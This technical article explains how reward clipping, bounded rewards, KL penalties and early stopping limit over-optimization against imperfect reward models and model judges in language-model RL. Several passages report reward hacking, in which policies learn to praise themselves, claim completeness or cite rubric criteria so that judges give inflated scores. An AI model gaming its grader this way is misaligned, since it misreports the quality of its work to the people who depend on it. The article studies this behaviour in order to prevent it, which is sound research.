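# Reward clipping, bounded rewards and KL penalties as limits on grader exploitation

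## How a model is trained against an imperfect grader

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader gives it a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For large language models, this stage comes late, after the model has learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model.

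The last step is a problem because the reward model makes mistakes. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective, requiring regularization", where regularization means any method that limits the optimization. Such a method can cap the score, map every score into a finite range, or penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Knowing exactly how training uses a score helps explain what each method can and can't do.

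### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call the policy.

One round of training goes like this. The training program takes a prompt from a dataset and samples one or more responses from the current policy. The grader scores each response. The program then compares the score with what it expected for that prompt, and the difference is the advantage: positive if the response did better than expected, negative if worse. Finally the update changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of responses with positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues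 (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the direction of the update as the average of

$$\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $a_t$ is the token it chose after the text $s_t$, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely, and the advantage decides whether to go that way and how far. Then the loop starts again with the updated policy, typically for hundreds of rounds.

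The score is usually one number for the entire response. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPD Before RL* that this number doesn't show which part of the response earned it. If a high-scoring answer contains both a careful derivation and a line of flattery, training reinforces both.

### Reward models and model judges

A reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Its training data are comparisons: people see two responses to a prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores $r$ to these choices:

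$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of 2 points to an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each of its reward models so that the untrained policy's average score is zero. More importantly, the scores have no upper limit. Under the formula, a response that leads by 5 points is preferred 99.3% of the time, and one that leads by 10 points is preferred 99.995% of the time. These two cases are hard to tell apart from human comparisons, but an algorithm that maximizes the raw score counts the second lead as twice the first.

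The other common grader is a general-purpose language model with instructions to judge, often with a rubric: a list of written criteria for the particular prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of how policies exploit such judges, describes this as a standard way to post-train models on tasks without verifiable answers. In the version that Wang and colleagues use in *OPD Before RL*, the judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as met ($g_j = 1$) or unmet ($g_j = 0$), and the reward is

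$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}.$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has three desired features with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one pitfall with weight −4. A response with the first two features and the pitfall scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. The maximum score is 1. The minimum is 0 unless the rubric has negative weights, which allow a bad enough response to score below 0.

### Why training amplifies a grader's errors

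Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{systematic bias} + \text{noise}$$

The left-hand side is the proxy reward, which training increases. Nobody observes true quality directly, so experimenters estimate it with a better measure than the proxy, such as a larger reward model, a stronger judge or human raters, and call the result the gold reward.

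Noise that changes from one grading to the next mostly washes out over many updates, since it favours no particular kind of response. It still has a price when someone selects on the score. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly means picking lucky ones, and the expected gain in gold reward is only a fraction of the gain in proxy reward:

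$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, half the apparent improvement is real. The shortfall is harmless because, under this model, more proxy reward always means more gold reward. In the experiments, the gold reward eventually fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise caused the drop.

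Bias is an obvious suspect, because it attaches to features that a policy can learn to produce. Take four responses to one prompt, with true qualities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The weakest ends with a confident statement that it answers the question completely, and the judge's bias adds 0.5 for statements like that. The scores come out as 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, with an average of 0.675. The best response beats the average by 0.025, the worst by 0.225. So the update pushes hardest toward the worst response, self-praise included. In the next round more of the samples praise themselves and collect the bonus, and the habit spreads. (If the bonus has a fixed size, the pressure fades once nearly every response carries the phrase, because the bonus no longer separates one response from another. By then the policy has the habit.)

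Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a judge's score plus a 0.5 bonus whenever a second judge found that the response praised itself. The first judge's score without the bonus served as the gold reward. On one dataset of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions, the proxy reward, which included the bonus, kept rising while the gold reward stalled or fell. Exploitation began late, at about step 478 on the instruction-following tasks and step 460 on the health questions. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unmodified judge, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

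A policy trained against a biased judge doesn't always learn the behaviour the judge rewards. In two of the eight combinations of dataset and bias that Wang and colleagues tried, it never did, probably because the behaviour was too rare in the policy's ordinary output. A flaw gets reinforced only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied the rates of these two events before training. The product correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred.

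Self-praise also appears without an injected bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier observations of models writing long self-evaluations that fool rubric judges. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science questions after it had learned to imitate a teacher's rubric-guided answers. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its responses contained rubric references or descriptions of their own correctness, structure or length. One response to a statistical physics problem included claims that it contained the full derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and it received a perfect score of 1.000. When the researchers regraded the flagged responses with the same judge, instructed to give no credit for such claims, the model's overall score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404.

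### From score to update: PPO and GRPO

The loop needs an expected score to compare each actual score with. The two most common algorithms get it in different ways.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, trains a second network called the critic alongside the policy. The critic predicts the expected reward, and the advantage is roughly the reward received minus that prediction. For language models, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. It's also hard to train well, because the reward model typically scores only the finished response, while the critic must make a prediction at every token.

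Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage. In the self-praise example, the standard deviation is 0.148, so the worst response, which praises itself, has an advantage of +1.52 and the best response has +0.17. With an unbiased judge, their advantages would have been −1.34 and +1.34.

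In both algorithms, the score enters the update through the advantage, so a change to the score matters only to the extent that it changes the advantage. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo much of such a change, because it rescales small differences as readily as large ones.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To penalize drift one needs a measure of it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of reinforcement learning:

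$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum is over all possible responses $y$, and the divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero.

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses contain self-praise and 50% of the trained policy's do. Counting only whether a response contains self-praise, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. At 90% self-praise it is 1.76 nats, and at 100% it is ln 10, or about 2.30. If the reference policy's rate were one in a thousand, the divergence at 100% would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. So KL divergence grows little when the trained policy does more of what the reference policy already does fairly often, and much more when it takes up something the reference policy almost never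 does, whether the behaviour is good or bad.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of KL divergence as a measure. Some changes to a policy increase it without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and increase it only slightly.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens. They multiply this estimate by a coefficient, beta, to get the KL penalty, and train the policy to maximize its score minus the penalty. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, so it affects the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* instead subtracts it directly in the training objective, with a beta of 0.04, so it doesn't enter the advantage calculation.

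### Where a limit can be set

The earliest place to intervene is the score itself, before the program computes any advantage. Reward clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit. Under a ceiling of 5, a response that the reward model scores at 9 counts as a 5. A bounded transform such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, also limits the score but levels off gradually instead of abruptly.

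PPO also uses clipping, but it clips a probability ratio rather than the reward. For each token, PPO divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that generated the sample. Schulman and colleagues clip this ratio in the objective to the range from $1 - \epsilon$ to $1 + \epsilon$, and suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token with positive advantage had probability 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in that update does not increase the objective further. This discourages larger changes but, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, it does not restrict the ratio itself or the KL divergence.

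The purpose of ratio clipping is stability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with it and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. But it does nothing about a wrong score. The next update measures its ratios from the new policy, so a token that gains the full 20% each time goes from 0.10 to 0.62 in ten updates. An exploit that keeps earning a positive advantage can still take over, only more slowly. (There may be some indirect benefit: Gao and colleagues found that PPO's built-in restraint seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they say they don't know why.)

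A penalty on the policy's distance from the reference works differently, because it applies to the drift accumulated over all of training, as long as the reference stays fixed. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative variant that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. In that variant, the penalty limits drift within a round, but the total drift can keep growing.

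The remaining option is to stop training early. This requires no change to the algorithm, but deciding when to stop requires some signal other than the proxy reward. In the self-praise runs, the proxy reward kept rising after exploitation had begun.

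## How real quality rises and falls as the proxy is optimized

Developers need to know how gold reward changes as training raises the proxy reward so they can decide when to stop. Asking people to grade every checkpoint of every run would cost too much, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human graders. Most later measurements of overoptimization use some version of their setup.

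### The synthetic experiment

The researchers used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of these proxies and graded the results with the gold model.

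They optimized in two ways. One was PPO with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but the selection still amounts to a new policy, and its KL divergence from the original has a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats, and at n = 60,000, the largest value they tried, it is 10. (Strictly, the formula is an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. For instance, if a model gives the same answer every time, picking among n copies changes nothing and the true KL divergence is zero.)

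One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winning response was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic, but when Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose smoothly to a peak and then fell, while proxy reward continued to rise.

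### Two formulas for gold reward

The averaged curves have a simple form if distance is measured by the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. Writing $R$ for the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the data separately for each combination of method and proxy. (This $b$ is unrelated to beta, the coefficient of a KL penalty.) Roughly, $a$ measures how fast gold reward rises at first, and $b$ measures how fast the grader's errors reduce that gain.

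The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable at short distances, because it has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, which can't be right. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and its height is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

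For best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, gold reward peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats (about n = 147), with a gain of 1 standard deviation of the gold score. The gain falls to 0.66 by n = 60,000 and to zero at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats.

In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends exponentially on the ratio of the constants. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats, while the same 20% reduction in the best-of-n example moves it only from 4 to 6.25 nats. A small error in a fitted constant can therefore make the predicted stopping point of a training run much too early or too late.

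### What moves the peak

Normally distributed noise can't account for the fall in gold reward, so Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if the longer answer is always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that more length is always better, and the policy then writes answers so long that this is no longer true. They report that optimized policies in other experiments wrote very long answers even where people would prefer short ones.

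Larger proxies are harder to over-optimize. For best-of-n, both constants change smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fits every size, and only $b$ falls as the proxy grows. So under the fitted law, proxy size makes little difference early in training, but with a larger proxy, real quality reaches a higher peak after more optimization.

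More data also helped, though the constants showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating a small dataset four times did not improve it.

Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger policies.

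### Why a nat means different things for different methods

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to reach the point where gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples. PPO builds each update on the last, and without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Stopping at 4 nats might therefore be right for best-of-n but much too early for PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

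Some of the KL divergence in a PPO run produces no gain in reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out the largest reward gain any policy could achieve for a given KL divergence, and compared real methods with that limit on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to it, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below.

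They also dispute the idea that reward gain grows with the square root of KL divergence. Their exact result is that the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient beta gains

$$\text{beta} \times \left[ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \right]$$

in the reward it optimizes. But the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, this expression works out to exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$. For other distributions the gain can differ, although *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) establishes a square-root ceiling whenever extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution.

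### The same rise and fall with other graders

One might hope to avoid overoptimization by getting rid of the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons directly. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty has a known form, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\text{beta}}$. Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant,

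$$r(y) = \text{beta} \times \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the recorded choices, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same expression with different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. Instead of a gold reward, they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

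This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for all three methods. Runs with loose KL limits often had their highest win rate after a quarter of a single pass through the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

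Small models overoptimized more here, whereas Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference. A likely reason is that a small DPO policy is also a small reward model, and small reward models are easier to exploit.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation for how a policy can exploit a grader that doesn't exist is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Imagine a prompt with three possible responses, and data in which one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. That could mean 50% each, or 1% each with the other 98% on C, which isn't in the data. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

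Model judges produce similar curves. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while a 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that had been trained for the task and reasoned before each verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the policy at its peak wins about 85% of comparisons with the later version. When the same kind of judge had no training for the task, the policy peaked lower but was rated higher at step 460, with 542 points.

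A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of how real quality rose and fell during optimization. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, yet judges that answered immediately led to higher peaks in real quality in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a limited check with a different gold judge was inconclusive, so the ranking may not carry over to other setups. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found that, in DPO, how accurately the implicit reward predicted people's choices showed little relation to the quality of the policy.

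### How much optimization the data can support

If a grader's errors decide where the peak lies, the right KL budget should depend on how much data the grader learned from. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward is of the order of

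$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

While $K$ is below $\log M$, more optimization can buy more quality. Beyond that point the data have nothing more to give.

The result comes from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy sees the comparisons and picks a relevant response. Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain over a policy that ignores rewards is at most

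$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

One of the proof's two parts ignores the limit on data. A policy that doesn't depend on rewards gets the average reward, and by a standard inequality, moving $K$ nats away from that policy adds at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive number $t$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The other ceiling doesn't depend on the KL budget. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields only average quality in expectation. The policy therefore can't do better than finding the best of roughly $2pM$ random draws. For $m$ draws from a normal distribution, the best exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ in expectation, which grows very slowly with $m$.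 Both ceilings apply, so the gain can't exceed the lower one.

A tournament shows how a policy can get near this ceiling. A million comparisons are enough to compare every pair of 1,414 responses once and rank them all. The policy then draws about $e^K$ relevant responses from this ranked set, as many as its KL budget allows, and picks the best. The same approach works with noisy human-like choices, given enough comparisons.

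In practice, the KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$, which adds about 0.7 nats each time the dataset doubles. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles $\log M$ from 6.9 to 13.8. If $p$ is close to 1, the supported budget doubles too, but the achievable gain grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, for a thousand times as much data.

A developer can use this to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. Even with $p = 1$ and a million comparisons, the upper bound levels off at 14.5 nats, while the guarantee from the tournament levels off at 7.3.

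### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any n and checked how this peak depended on $M$.

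They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses as an ideal KL-penalized policy would. The table gives the share of variation in the peaks ($R^2$) that each candidate formula explained. In the rows with noisy labels, some preferences were decided by chance, as they are with people, which changed about a third of the full set of labels.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
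|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker, because the two formulas are nearly indistinguishable over this range of $M$. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ with exact labels and the two larger proxies, but couldn't separate the formulas for the smallest proxy.

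The budget rule rests mainly on theory, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the number of nats at which it occurs. The fitted formulas also include a free constant, so they test the shape of the growth but not the factor of 1.4. No experiment involved people's preferences or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Since PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n, a budget in nats that suits one could be quite wrong for the other.

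The law doesn't seem to depend heavily on the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. The researchers checked the gold scores for four prompts and found all four distributions skewed towards low values, yet the fits were good.

### Why one law levels off and the other turns down

Aouad and colleagues report that gold reward stops improving once $K$ passes $\log M$, while in Gao and colleagues' curves it falls. Both results can be right because they describe different things.

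The data law describes the best possible use of the comparisons. In the proof, the grader scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, so a response unlike anything in the comparisons gets an average score. Optimizing harder against this grader can't reduce expected quality, which stays flat once the comparisons offer no further gain. Real reward models often give high scores to unfamiliar responses, and quality turns down because strong optimization finds those responses.

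The experiment doesn't conflict with this either, because it uses only the peak of each dataset's curve. The peaks can get higher as the data grow even if every curve falls after its peak. The two laws are also consistent with each other. At the peak of the best-of-n curve, $R = a d/2$, so if $a$ stays about the same and the KL divergence at the peak grows with $\log M$, the height of the peak grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

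### What stopping at the right point could gain

A limit that only sets how far the policy moves along its curve can at best reach the curve's peak. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. We can work out how precisely such a limit must be set by dividing each of their formulas by its peak height, which removes both constants. If $u$ is the distance $d$ divided by the distance at the peak, the share of the peak gain achieved is $u(2-u)$ for best-of-n and $u(1-\ln u)$ for reinforcement learning.

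| KL divergence spent, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| the same | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 times | 75% | 89% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |

The peak is broad. In the earlier example with its peak at n = 147, any n between about 6 and 22,000 keeps at least three quarters of the gain. A developer who can only guess where the peak is should guess low, because overshooting the ideal KL divergence loses more of the gain than undershooting it by the same factor. Stopping at a quarter of the ideal loses 25% of the gain with best-of-n sampling and 15% with reinforcement learning, while going to four times the ideal loses 100% and 39%, respectively.

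Stopping early matters most when the grader is poor, but it can't make up for a poor grader. Suppose a weaker proxy has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. Its gain peaks at 0.63 at about n = 12 and falls to −0.84 by n = 60,000, well below where the policy started. Stopping at the peak avoids a loss of nearly 1.5 standard deviations of gold reward, compared with 0.34 for the better proxy. But the peak of 0.63 is still lower than the better proxy's gain of 0.66 at n = 60,000. For best-of-n and related methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which gold reward must eventually fall and a procedure for finding the best setting.

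One way to raise the peak is to collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and the constants stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an additional gain of $b\,d \ln k$, which would grow with every extra stage. In practice, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization diminished over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust variant, though it left less room for optimization.

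Another option is to lower the scores of unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-n by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. As n increased, real quality rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving with the penalty.

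## Clipping and rescaling the score

A developer can pass every score through the same formula, which either cuts scores off at a limit or shifts and scales them, without training a second network to recognize unusual responses. Reinforcement learning researchers first used these operations to keep updates at a manageable size.

### Clipping in Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained neural networks to play seven Atari games, using the change in the game's score as the reward. Some games give out single points and others hundreds, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too large for another. During training, the researchers therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They warned that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from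 small ones. The 2015 version, DQN, clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but clipping reduces both to 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, observed that an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score often rather than to score many points. To remove this distortion, they built PopArt, which keeps the original rewards but standardizes the agent's learning targets (estimates of total future reward) using a running mean and standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same.

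PopArt kept gradient sizes similar across games, as clipping was meant to do. For 95% of the 57 games, typical gradient sizes fell within a range of less than two orders of magnitude, compared with almost four for clipping and more than six with neither method. The PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, and it did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 games and worse on the rest. In Time Pilot, it rushed to shoot a mothership that gives many points, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

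Later tests also show that PopArt solves a problem of scale. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned all 57 games. With PopArt, its median score was 110% of human performance on clipped rewards and 101% on unclipped ones. Without PopArt, the corresponding figures were about 60% and close to zero. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), an agent playing a toy game scored 0.002 when the rewards were multiplied by 1,000, and PopArt raised this to 0.996. When the rewards were divided by 1,000, both versions played almost at random. (Many later Atari agents used neither clipping nor PopArt, but compressed large values with a nonlinear function, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).)

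Clipping an Atari score throws away true information because the score is the actual goal of the game, whereas a reward model's score is only a proxy. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that very large rewards can lose their connection to quality and make it hard for the critic to learn. If so, ignoring differences among the highest scores could be an advantage, since a method that preserves them would also preserve the extra score gained through an exploit.

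### Five responses to one prompt

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 to five responses, A to E. The first four scores are accurate, but response E is mostly confident filler and deserves a 1. The scores have a mean $\mu$ of 4 and a standard deviation $s$ of 3.63.

The table shows how four common operations affect these scores. The last column compares E's advantage with D's, using the average of the five transformed scores as the expected score.

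| Operation | Formula | A | B | C | D | E | E's advantage ÷ D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Standardizing | (r − μ)/s | −1.10 | −0.83 | −0.28 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 3.0 |
| Min-max scaling | (r − min)/(max − min) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Clipping to μ ± s | min(max(r, μ − s), μ + s) | 0.37 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7.63 | 1.7 |
| Fixed ceiling of 5 | min(r, 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

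### Shifting and scaling set no limit

Standardizing subtracts the mean from every score and divides by the standard deviation. Developers also call this whitening, especially when they compute the statistics over one batch of responses. (With several variables, whitening also removes the correlations between them, but a single score has none to remove.)

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the advantages, because the expected score falls by the same amount. Dividing by $s$ makes every advantage $s$ times smaller, so the update gets smaller but keeps its direction. Response E still gets a push three times as strong as D's. In GRPO the update also keeps its size, because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the division by $s$.

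Scaling does matter when training includes a KL penalty. Maximizing

$$\frac{r}{s} - \text{beta} \times D_{\text{KL}}$$

leads to the same policy as maximizing

$$r - (s \times \text{beta}) \times D_{\text{KL}}.$$

In the example, standardizing therefore has the same effect as multiplying beta by 3.63. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would have the same effect as halving beta. A developer who standardizes scores without adjusting beta has changed the strength of the KL penalty, perhaps without noticing.

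Standardizing can also limit the effect of a single extreme value. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if each new value enters the running averages with weight $w$ before it is standardized, the result always lies between $-\sqrt{(1-w)/w}$ and $\sqrt{(1-w)/w}$. For $w = 0.0001$, the result lies between −100 and 100, however extreme the raw value. This protects the network from one enormous update, but the policy can still learn an exploit from thousands of ordinary updates that favour it.

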